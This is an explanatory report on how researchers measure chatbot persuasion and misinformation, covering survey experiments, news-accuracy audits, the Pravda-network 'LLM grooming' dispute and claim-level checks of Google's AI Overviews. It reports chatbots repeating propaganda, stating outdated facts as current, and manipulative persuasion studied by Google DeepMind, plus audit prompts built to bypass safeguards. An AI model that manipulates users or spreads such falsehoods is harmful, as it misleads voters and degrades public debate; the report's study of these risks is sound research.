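# Measuring how generative AI affects public debate: misinformation and persuasion by chatbots

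## What has to be measured, from a chatbot's answer to public opinion

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video in response to instructions. Hundreds of millions of people have started using it since the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Political scientists, psychologists and computer scientists have been trying to measure how it affects public debate: whether chatbots give people false information, whether they change political opinions, and whether they leave the public better or worse informed.

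The results depend heavily on the method. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied American voters' opinions of universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the government to everyone. In one experiment, a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued a case moved opinion about ten times as much as eight weeks in which a chatbot slipped arguments into ordinary chats. The single conversation shows how persuasive a chatbot is once a political conversation is under way, while the eight-week test shows how much persuasion takes place when people use a chatbot for their own purposes.

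### Chatbots and web search

A chatbot is a program that replies in ordinary language to what a user types or says. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict likely next words. Companies then train the models further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Without access to outside sources, a model can draw only on patterns from its training text, which stops at some date. It may still give a fluent, confident answer if a user asks about yesterday's election result.

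Web search changes this because the software queries a search engine and gives the model passages from the resulting pages. The model writes its answer from them, usually with links. A voter can then get current public information that nobody had to compile in advance. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* describes one such tool and presents this as the main attraction, but also lists confident false statements and ideological bias among the remaining risks. Search also complicates testing. An error may come from the model, a poor source page, or the model's summary of a good page, and the same question can get a different answer a week later because the web has changed.

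### The chain from output to public

A false or slanted answer affects public opinion only if someone encounters it, believes it or at least shifts a little towards it, and the shift outlasts the conversation. To affect a vote or a vaccination, the shift must also change what the person does. And the individual changes must add up across a public in which other people are hearing other things.

Researchers use different methods at different points in this chain. In an audit, they ask a chatbot a fixed set of questions and grade the answers. This gives an error rate for those questions but no information about readers. Usage records and surveys show who encounters which content. To find out whether people believe what they read, researchers mostly run survey experiments, in which they randomly assign paid participants to a message or conversation within a questionnaire. In field experiments,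 they also assign people randomly, but study them as they use a product or go about their lives much as usual.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) uses misinformation to illustrate three layers of measurement: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. A capability test can show that a system is likely to produce incorrect statements. Whether anyone is misled depends on who uses the system, in what setting, and whether a label marks the content as synthetic. Systemic impact, such as a loss of trust in shared media, also depends on social norms and institutions, including fact-checkers. Some harms are too small to detect in individual users and can be seen only across a whole society.

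That scheme has no separate place for whether the output reaches anyone. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier research mainly for this omission. They draw on political scientist John Zaller's idea that a voter must receive a message before accepting it. Campaigns spend much of their money on getting messages to voters through advertising, phone calls and door-to-door visits, while experimenters get past this step by paying people to take part.

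The omission can reverse a conclusion, as research on Covid-19 vaccines and Facebook shows. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand combined survey results with viewing figures to estimate the effect of more than 13,000 posts. According to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), posts fact-checkers had flagged as false were more persuasive per view than factual stories that cast doubt on the vaccines. But the factual stories had 46 times the total impact because many more people saw them. One of the most viewed was a true newspaper report about a doctor who happened to die shortly after vaccination.

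A sounder way to measure a message's effect on belief than asking people how convincing they find it is to compare the opinions of people who have seen it with those of people who haven't. People's ratings of how persuasive a message is rarely track how persuasive it actually is. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for basing a risk rating of its o1 model mainly on such ratings.

To see whether a change lasts, researchers survey participants again. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, on immigration policy, a chatbot conversation raised support by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and 0.21 points of that remained after five weeks. Only 3,412 of the 5,198 participants answered the second survey. Such dropout is common in follow-ups, and those who return may differ from those who do not. Researchers also need to measure action separately, because the chatbots that change opinions most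 may not be the best at getting people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compared different models and persuasion strategies, and found that the ones that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign a petition.

### Misinformation, persuasion and manipulation

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intention behind it; when someone spreads it deliberately, it is usually called disinformation. Persuasion is an effect on a person, which Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, define as altering someone's belief, position or opinion on a specific matter. Either can occur without the other. A chatbot can talk someone out of a conspiracy theory with accurate facts, and a false answer about a polling date can fail to persuade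 a reader who knows the correct one. The story of the doctor's death is harder to classify, because every statement in it may be true while the impression it leaves is wrong.

Manipulation is harder to define. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats it as a harmful subset of persuasion. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons that the other person is free to weigh. Manipulation bypasses that weighing, for instance by exploiting a cognitive bias or misrepresenting information. Deception, which means deliberately causing false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws a similar line but notes that researchers disagree about how to identify manipulation in practice. Ethicists may disagree, for example, about whether an emotional appeal is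 manipulative or a fair argument.

The dispute affects measurement because a change of opinion looks the same on a questionnaire however it came about. In experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, Akbulut and colleagues therefore measured both how often the model used manipulative cues and how far participants' beliefs and behaviour changed. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the amount of change. A count of manipulative phrases in chatbot transcripts is thus poor evidence that anyone was manipulated, though Akbulut and colleagues consider the attempt itself wrong. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

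### How to read an experimental result

People who discuss politics with chatbots differ from people who do not in age, education, interest in politics and much else, so simply comparing their opinions reveals little about the chatbot's effect. Random assignment solves this by letting chance alone decide who talks to the persuasive chatbot. The groups are then alike on average in every respect, so a later difference larger than chance would produce must come from that chatbot.

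The comparison group, or control group, shows what would have happened anyway. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments so far, in which control participants had no persuasive conversation. Akbulut and colleagues instead gave their control group information cards that favoured one side, so their effects measure only what the chatbot added beyond the cards. Comparing these effects directly with effects measured against no persuasion would underrate the chatbot.

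Researchers often report an effect in percentage points, which can mean either a shift in average agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 or a shift in the share of people who give a certain answer. The second is often larger, since a person who moves from neutral to mild support counts as a whole new supporter. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers are spread, gives a common unit for studies that use different scales. The effect of the open conversation in Velez and colleagues' experiment can be reported as 0.36 standard deviations, about half a point on a five-point scale, or 21 percentage points in the share of people supporting a payment of $1,500 a month.

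A confidence interval shows the uncertainty that comes from studying a sample. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95 percent of their 95 percent intervals would contain the true value. For the 21-point effect, the interval ran from 16.9 to 24.9. For the eight weeks of hidden persuasion, the estimated effect on the same question was 1 point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7. That interval includes zero, so the result is compatible with no effect.

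Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before seeing the results, so that researchers can't run twenty comparisons and report only the one that came out well. It rarely covers everything in a paper. Velez and colleagues preregistered the comparison in standard deviations, but they converted it into shares of supporters afterwards and labelled the conversion as a later addition.

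All these techniques serve internal validity, which is confidence that the treatment caused the difference among these participants. Random assignment does not help with external validity, which is whether the result carries over to other people and settings. Paid participants read what the experimenter puts in front of them. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that people outside experiments can ignore a source and also see competing messages. Experiments may therefore overstate a chatbot's effect, but they could also understate it. Velez and colleagues observe that participants in survey experiments meet an unfamiliar chatbot once, whereas a real user may have months of history with a chatbot and trust it more.

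### A toy calculation

Simple multiplication shows how far an effect can shrink between an experiment and a population. The figures here are invented. Suppose a conversation with a chatbot raises support for a policy by 10 percentage points, 5 percent of the population has such a conversation, and a third of the effect lasts:

10 points × 0.05 × 1/3 ≈ 0.17 points

In a country of a million adults, 50,000 have the conversation, 5,000 more of them support the policy as a result, and about 1,700 of those changes last. Doubling the number of people who have the conversation would increase the lasting change as much as doubling its persuasive effect. If half the population had the conversation, support would rise by 1.7 percentage points, enough to decide a close referendum.

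The 10 points and the one third are realistic, but the 5 percent is arbitrary. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of the leading models of early 2025 at about 10 points on a 0–100 scale, and found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect of one model, GPT-4o, remained after a month.

The calculation assumes that the people the chatbot reaches respond as the experiment's participants did, but they may be harder to persuade. People who bring up politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and Velez and colleagues note that such people's attitudes tend to be the hardest to change. The calculation also leaves out rival chatbots arguing the other side, repeated conversations, and anything users pass on to friends.

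### From the fears of 2023 to the studies of 2026

Public alarm came before most of the evidence. Nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote in the 2023–2024 election cycle, and *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) collects forecasts from the time, including one of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". Commentators worried most about fabricated videos and propaganda tailored to each voter. In one survey of AI researchers, 86 percent expressed significant or extreme concern about AI's role in spreading false information.

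Simon and Altay conclude that the predicted effects did not appear and that politicians' willingness to lie mattered far more. Older research gave them good reason to be sceptical. Across 40 field experiments, the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. However, those experiments tested conventional campaigning, and a chatbot that answers each objection as it comes up persuades differently.

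Early experiments with language models were modest in scope, and some looked for benefits. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in a divisive online conversation an AI assistant that suggested how to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents speak, but their policy positions did not change. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested whether political messages are more persuasive when tailored to the individual. Messages from GPT-4 persuaded people, but tailoring them brought no detectable gain. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, also found that single AI-written messages shifted attitudes, even on polarised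 subjects such as an assault weapons ban.

Researchers then moved from studying messages to studying conversations, in larger studies. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain talk with 19 models about 707 political issues. Another team, whose work Vargiu and Nai describe, ran experiments around national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, a chatbot shifted support for a presidential candidate by 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale, more than the average political advertisement does. By June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems were better than champion debaters and professional canvassers at changing minds in text chats.

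Nearly all of these experiments put paid participants in a conversation about politics. Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot platform and recruited 3,160 people to use it, to find out what happens when users choose the subject. Their results appeared in November 2026.

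## Testing chatbots for false claims about the news

Researchers audit chatbots to measure how often they give false information, and the results appear to conflict. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports an error rate of 35 percent for ten leading chatbots. In the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists found a significant problem in 45 percent of answers. Yet Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test in which the best chatbots correctly answered more than nine in ten questions about the day's news. The three teams asked different questions and counted different things as errors, and none of their figures measures how often ordinary users get false answers.

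### How an audit works

Auditors first choose what to ask about. For each edition of its *AI False Claims Monitor*, NewsGuard, a New York company that rates the reliability of news sources, takes ten claims from a catalogue of provably false statements spreading online. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC and chose questions that audiences had typed into search engines, such as "Who is the Pope?" Mirac Suzgun and James Zou of Stanford University generated their questions from BBC articles published the same day.

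Two exercises by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, show how much this choice matters. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Some answers were out of date, but no chatbot repeated the core misinformation on sensitive topics such as voter ID. In August 2026, the charity asked models about fake images and false claims then circulating online (Full Fact, 2026). Several repeated misinformation, even after Full Fact had published its corrections.

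NewsGuard tests each claim with three differently worded prompts. The neutral prompt asks about the claim without suggesting an answer, the leading prompt assumes it is true and asks for details, and the malicious prompt tries to make the chatbot produce the falsehood, sometimes with instructions meant to bypass its safeguards. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Suzgun and Zou added one false detail to otherwise plausible questions, and the accuracy of four leading chatbots fell from between 88 and 96 percent to between 19 and 70 percent. The most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64 percent of the time.

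NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the leading and malicious prompts as realistic. Some people go to a chatbot to confirm what they already believe, and propagandists use chatbots to mass-produce falsehoods. These are different risks, because someone who asks for a fake news story is not misled by it. Averaging over the three prompts also gives each equal weight, regardless of how common it is in real use.

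Auditors must also decide which product to test, and in which language. The EBU and BBC used free versions with default settings, because most people do. Their member broadcasters, many of which normally block AI companies from accessing their articles, lifted those blocks for the test, so the chatbots had better access to reliable news than usual. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025), a NewsGuard audit in seven languages, found that chatbots failed more than half the time in Russian and in Chinese. Suzgun and Zou found average accuracy of 79 percent in Hindi and about 90 percent in five other regional services. The models read Hindi well, but their searches often returned English pages on the same broad topic with different details.

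A chatbot may answer the same question differently from one session to the next, so an auditor who asks only once can't tell whether an error is consistent or occasional. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, asked each chatbot every question four times in each of two countries. When judging whether false claims were true, ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok contradicted themselves in 3 to 4 percent of comparisons and Gemini in 17 percent.

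NewsGuard grades chatbots' answers as debunks, non-responses or misinformation, and it counts a false claim repeated with a note of caution as misinformation. In a 2024 audit of Russian narratives, reported in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*, 152 of 570 answers contained the false claim outright and another 29 repeated it with a disclaimer. Including the answers with disclaimers raises the error rate from 27 to 32 percent. Accuracy also depended on question format in Suzgun and Zou's tests, falling by 16 to 17 points when they replaced multiple-choice questions with open ones.

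### NewsGuard's monitor and the effect of refusals

In the last step, calculating the rate of false claims, the auditor must decide how to count refusals. NewsGuard's headline figure, the share of all responses that repeat a false claim, rose from 18 percent in August 2024 to 35 percent in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links both changes to AI companies' decisions to give their chatbots web access and make them less cautious about news and politics.

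The broader failure rate in NewsGuard (2025), which also counts refusals, fell from 49 to 35 percent. The chatbots repeated more falsehoods but also debunked more of them.

The rate varies across editions. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* reports that 90 of 300 responses contained misinformation in the first edition, in 2024. Talbot and Olson's *AI False Claims Monitor* (2025) reports 94 of 330 for June 2025, and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports 20 percent for July. The last column of the table excludes refusals, so it shows how often the chatbots were wrong when they answered.

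| Edition | Source | False | No answer | Debunked | False, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2024 | MediaPost | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | NewsGuard | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | Talbot and Olson | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | NewsGuard | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | NewsGuard | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

On that measure, the rate rose from 26 to 35 percent over the year, well short of doubling, and it was higher than either figure in the first edition. The best measure depends on what people do after a refusal. The refusal does no harm if they look the matter up in a reliable newspaper, but a debunk would have helped them if they go on to believe the post that prompted the question.

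The monitor also uses new claims each time, so a change in the rate may come from the news rather than the chatbots. NewsGuard suggests that chatbots did better in July 2025 because there were fewer fast-moving stories. For January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of more than 28 percent for 11 chatbots. NewsGuard tested the same 11 again in May 2026 but did not give the rate on its public page.

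NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results. It sells AI companies data for blocking false claims and now cites the 35 percent figure to promote its own AI answer service. This is a reason to want outside checks, though it doesn't make the figure wrong. NewsGuard has given researchers prompts on request so they can run their own tests.

### How precise the rate is

The number of answers in an edition follows from its design:

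10 claims × 3 prompts × 11 chatbots = 330 answers

If each answer were independent of the others, a rate of 28 percent would have a 95 percent margin of error of about 5 points:

1.96 × √(0.28 × 0.72 / 330) ≈ 0.048

When one answer about a claim is wrong, other answers about it are more likely to be wrong too. In June 2025, Talbot and Olson asked 11 chatbots about a rumour that flight-tracking data showed Chinese cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran. The Telegraph and an Australian news site had spread the story, so web searches found it in normally reliable sources, and six of the chatbots repeated it as fact. Far fewer would probably have repeated a rumour that newspapers had already debunked.

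Statisticians describe this resemblance with a correlation. At 0, two answers about the same claim are no more alike than any other two. At 1, all answers about a claim are the same, and the audit has in effect only ten observations. The effective sample size is the number of independent answers that would give the same precision. With 33 answers per claim and an assumed correlation of 0.2, it is:

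330 / (1 + 32 × 0.2) = 330 / 7.4 ≈ 45

Replacing 330 with 45 in the formula above increases the margin to about 13 points, so the true rate behind the 28 percent figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 41 percent. Adding chatbots barely helps, because answers on ten claims can never be equivalent to more than 50 independent answers, however many chatbots are tested. Using twenty claims would double the effective sample to about 90.

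Under the same assumption, the 17-point rise between August 2024 and August 2025 has a margin of error of about 18 points, so chance in the selection of claims could explain it. With a correlation of 0.1, the margin would be about 14 points, and the rise would exceed it. The fall in refusals is too large for chance to explain under either assumption.

Each chatbot's score is based on only 30 answers. The Decoder reported that in August 2025 Claude had the lowest error rate, at 10 percent, followed by Gemini at 16.67 percent. The difference between three wrong answers and five is too small to establish a ranking. Perplexity's change is harder to dismiss, because it debunked every claim in August 2024 but repeated false claims 47 percent of the time a year later.

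### An audit of ordinary news questions

The EBU and BBC study was much larger and used no questions meant to trick the chatbots. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 core questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They began each question by asking the chatbot to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Without knowing which chatbot had written each answer, 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to the core questions and 353 answers to local ones. They rated accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the chatbot had added its own opinions to the broadcaster's reporting. A problem counted as significant if it made a material difference, for example if an inaccuracy could mislead the reader.

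Forty-five percent of the answers to core questions had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 percent, followed by accuracy at 20 percent and missing context at 14 percent. An answer could be entirely true and still count toward the 45 percent because it had no links, so that figure is not the share of answers that were false.

Gemini's results also raise the overall rate. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, while no other chatbot had them in more than 24 percent. It produced 483 of the 848 answers with such problems, according to the EBU's published counts. Without Gemini, the share of answers with any significant problem would be about 34 percent. The four chatbots had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, from 18 to 22 percent.

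Many of the inaccuracies were old facts that chatbots presented as current. In late May 2025, ChatGPT named Francis as the living pope, although he had died in April, and Copilot made the same mistake in an answer that also gave the date of his death. The questions varied widely in difficulty. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 48 percent of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. A different set of 30 reasonable questions could have produced a noticeably different overall rate.

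The graders knew the subjects well, but they worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for readers and want more control over how AI companies use their articles. Hiding the chatbots' names stopped the graders from favouring one over another, but they could still have judged all the chatbots harshly. To guard against this, project teams checked whether there was clear evidence for each significant problem.

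The BBC had run an earlier round in December 2024. Among answers that BBC journalists graded, the share with a significant problem fell from 51 percent in that round to 37 percent in the second, and the share with a significant inaccuracy fell from 31 to 25 percent. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the rounds differed. The first used paid versions of three of the four chatbots, so the switch to free ones may hide some progress. The organisers of the second round also had to fix their questions further in advance, so they included fewer breaking stories, on which chatbots do worst, and this may have exaggerated the improvement.

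The BBC found improvement over roughly the same period that NewsGuard's headline rate got worse. Web search could explain both results, because it helps chatbots answer questions that many good news reports cover but makes them less accurate when most pages on a subject repeat a hoax.

### Chatbots compared with search engines

A chatbot's error rate is easier to interpret next to the error rate of what people would otherwise use. In July 2026, NewsGuard and the American public radio network NPR compared chatbots with search engines in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published by NPR. They took 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to the six most commonly used chatbots in the United States, all with web access. NPR entered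 the same questions into four search engines and collected the AI summaries that three of the engines showed above their results.

To count as a debunk, an answer had to open with a correct reply or a challenge to the false premise, analyse the claim or its sources accurately, and reach the right conclusion. NPR classed answers that met none of these criteria as complete failures and those that met only some as muddled. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, which had never reported it. The chatbot did not mention until its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation, and NPR did not count the answer as a debunk.

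The chatbots debunked about three quarters of the narratives. They failed less often than the search engines, while the AI summaries failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives they covered, but Bing's failed to debunk most of theirs. NPR judged the search engines leniently, failing a results page only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. A page could pass because of one sound article near the bottom, where many people would never scroll. This leniency makes the chatbots' lower failure rate more convincing. However, NPR checked only the gist of each answer, and an answer that rejects a hoax can still contain other statements that its sources do not support.

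Google objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions. DuckDuckGo made similar criticisms. If such questions are rare, the failure rate is a poor measure of everyday harm. Their rarity does not undermine the comparison, though, because the search engines were tested on the same questions.

Microsoft said its AI answers draw on search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. The failed queries that NPR shared with the company no longer produce a summary. A company can fix its answers to the questions in a published audit without fixing anything else, which is one reason to use new claims in each audit, as NewsGuard does.

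The result does not show that chatbots have improved since NewsGuard's January audit, because NPR and NewsGuard used no malicious prompts in this test and covered fewer, more popular chatbots. Some of the narratives were also months old, which gave fact-checkers time to publish corrections.

### Why tests of the Pravda network disagree

Audits disagree most sharply about the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources in many languages. According to NewsGuard, the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, which spread just 207 false claims. Few researchers think that human readers are the main audience. NewsGuard and others accuse the network of "LLM grooming", or flooding the web with falsehoods so that large language models pick them up. A model could absorb the falsehoods during training, or a chatbot could find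 the network's pages when it searches the web.

In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on claims from the Pravda network. NewsGuard editor McKenzie Sadeghi reports in *AI and Data Voids* (2025) that the chatbots repeated the claims as fact about a third of the time, often with links to Pravda articles. For example, several chatbots confirmed that a Russian missile strike had killed a Danish pilot, though the pilot never existed.

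Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test on 22 April 2025. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, in four sessions in Britain and four in Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5 percent) supported the false claim. Both samples are small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap between 33 and 5 percent.

Alyukov and colleagues took only five of their 13 questions from NewsGuard's report. Of the other eight, listed in an appendix, three concern famous claims that journalists have often debunked, such as "Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine?", and five concern obscure details found only in pro-Kremlin sources. All 13 are neutral and require a yes or no. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard relied on obscure prompts meant to evade safety filters, and criticise it for not publishing the full set. NewsGuard replies to such criticism that propagandists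 do use chatbots in this way.

The choice of chatbots probably contributed too. Alyukov and colleagues chose four widely used ones, which left out Inflection's Pi and Perplexity, the two with the highest error rates in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit. Also, by late April, NewsGuard's report had drawn wide attention to the false claims it described, and NewsGuard warns that repeating an audit later gives different results because chatbots start to cite the debunks. In NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), the failure rate on the network's claims had fallen to 24 percent, even with refusals counted as failures.

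Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of counting answers as repeating a claim even when they flagged it as disinformation. Under NewsGuard's published rules, a claim repeated with a caveat counts as misinformation, but a clear rejection counts as a debunk. Differences in grading seem to explain only a little of the gap. In Alyukov and colleagues' data, about ten answers cited Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports" without endorsing the claim. Counting all of them as failures would raise the rate from 5 to about 7 percent.

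The teams also disagree about the cause. Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, topics on which little reliable material exists online, so that poor sources dominate search results. In their test, 34 answers linked to Pravda sites, all in response to NewsGuard's questions or the obscure ones rather than the three about famous claims. If grooming had worked, they argue, links to the network should have appeared in answers to every kind of question. They conclude that ordinary users are unlikely to encounter the network's claims, because a user would have to ask something very specific about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards would also have to fail.

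Sadeghi accepts that data voids matter but argues that propagandists exploit them. Once dozens of sites have repeated an invented name, a search for that name finds little besides those sites. Alyukov and colleagues respond that the network translates pro-Kremlin material wholesale, whether or not Western media cover the subject, and that a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on obscure stories. The two sides largely agree on how a false claim gets into a chatbot's answer but disagree about whether anyone planned it, which an audit of the answers can't determine.

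The pattern of links is also limited evidence, because only four of the 21 false answers in Alyukov and colleagues' test used a Pravda link as support. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never linked to the network. Data voids may explain why Copilot, which produced most of the links, cited Pravda sites, but that would not explain most of the false answers. A model that learned a falsehood in training might repeat it without a link, and neither team's test could reliably detect this. A better test would switch off web search and compare models trained with and without the network's articles.

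Later work gives the data-void explanation some support. Suzgun and Zou sorted 1,497 wrong answers by cause and found that more than 70 percent came from chatbots that had failed to find a relevant page or had relied on a different one. Chatbots that found the right page almost always answered correctly. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that in his tests chatbots were wrong more often where there were many dubious sources and few reliable ones.

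The choice of remedy depends on why chatbots repeat the Pravda network's claims. Some developers already remove the network's sites from their training data, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes, but chatbots can still find pages through search. Blocking the sites in search also has limits. Sadeghi reports that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but were repeating the same stories from other propaganda outlets. She recommends checking answers against a list of known false claims, a service NewsGuard sells. Alyukov and colleagues prefer warnings on searches that hit a data void and more support for journalism that fills it. Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers.

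## Checking each statement against the source it cites

An audit that gives each answer a single grade can miss many errors, because one answer often contains a dozen factual claims. Some researchers therefore split answers into single factual statements, called atomic claims, and compare each one with the pages the answer cites.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, checked claims in AI Overviews, the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results, against the pages they cited. The cited pages failed to support 11.0 percent of the claims. The share of claims that were false could be different, because an unsupported claim can still be true and a cited page can itself be wrong.

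### From a search to a verdict

Every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, Xu and colleagues collected the searches that Google listed as trending in the United States. A program entered all 55,393 searches into Google, each in a fresh browser with no search history. Whenever a summary appeared, the program saved its text and links, then downloaded the linked pages. Auditors need saved copies because the summaries keep changing. When the same search produced a summary on two days, the wording was identical in fewer than one in a thousand cases.

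Google showed a summary for 13.7 percent of the searches, but for 64.7 percent of those phrased as questions. The rate for political searches was 7.5 percent, and Google says it limits summaries on sensitive topics. These rates may not hold for Google searches in general, since more than half of the trending searches were about sport.

Next, a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, divided each summary into claims that make sense on their own, with names in place of pronouns. The same model then compared the claims with the text of the pages the summary cited and gave each claim one of five labels.

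| Label | Meaning | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | 84.61% |
| Vague | A cited page supports it in broader terms | 4.36% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree about it | 1.39% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.66% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 6.98% |

The last three labels make up the 11.0 percent. In 4.1 percent of cases, the cited pages contradicted the claim or conflicted with one another, and in 7.0 percent the retrieved text did not address the claim. One summary called Artemis II a mission that orbits the Moon, but according to a cited page, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

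A typical summary contained 12 claims, so even a modest error rate affects many summaries. If unsupported claims were spread randomly across summaries, only about a quarter of 12-claim summaries would have none (0.89¹² ≈ 0.25). In fact, 42 percent of summaries were fully supported, which suggests that unsupported claims cluster in certain summaries, though most summaries still had at least one.

### Errors made by the judge

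Fact-checking models make mistakes, so researchers compare a sample of their work with human judgments. Two annotators reviewed the claims that Grok had extracted from 100 summaries. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims were faulty, but the model had missed 273 other facts, about one in six. Nobody checked whether the missed facts had support. In one example from Xu and colleagues, a summary names four television channels showing a sports event, but the model extracted claims about only three.

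The annotators also judged 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. In the other two, the model had overstated the support for a claim. This is a good result, but the sample is small. The "clear" label covers 82,933 claims, and 20 checks can't rule out that 5 percent of them are really unsupported, which would raise the overall rate from 11 to about 15 percent.

The check on the "omitted" label may also be weaker than it looks, because annotators may not have searched all the cited pages for passages the model had overlooked. They worked from the pages the model had matched to each claim, and the model was instructed to match none when it found nothing.

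Other problems push the measured rate up. The program did not read social media posts or videos, so a claim taken from YouTube could look unsupported. If all the contradicted or omitted claims in summaries that cited such platforms were in fact supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3 percent. In the climate category, only 48 percent of claims passed, mainly because temperatures and forecasts had changed before the program downloaded the pages.

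When researchers know how often a judge errs, they can correct for it. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, used a model called HallOumi to check Google's summaries on medical questions, and it found support for 47.1 percent of the cited statements they could test. Human coders judged 100 statements as well. HallOumi recognised 76.1 percent of those the coders considered supported (its sensitivity) and 90.9 percent of those they considered unsupported (its specificity). The observed rate combines supported statements that HallOumi recognised with unsupported ones that it passed by mistake:

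observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

(0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) ≈ 0.567

The corrected estimate is 56.7 percent, with a confidence interval from 45.3 to 68.6 percent. The interval is wide because the coders judged few statements.

### Why support rates differ between audits

By that estimate, about 43 percent of the cited medical statements lacked support, compared with 11 percent of claims in Xu and colleagues' audit. In a third audit of AI Overviews, Oumi, the company that makes HallOumi, found no support for 33 percent of claims. Oumi ran the audit for The New York Times in late 2025 and early 2026, using a set of difficult factual questions called SimpleQA.

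The questions explain part of the difference. Those in the medical study averaged 44 words, far longer than a typical search. But the judges also had different amounts of text to check against. Xu and colleagues let their judges use any page cited in the summary. Agnoli and colleagues allowed only the pages linked to the statement being checked, so a claim fails if the evidence is on a different page that the summary cites elsewhere. Oumi used only the passages that the links pointed to, so a claim fails if the evidence is elsewhere on the page.

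The looser rule is better for detecting whether Google's model invented something. The stricter rules better reflect what a reader would find by following the link, though Agnoli and colleagues note that readers rarely check.

### True, supported, credible and complete

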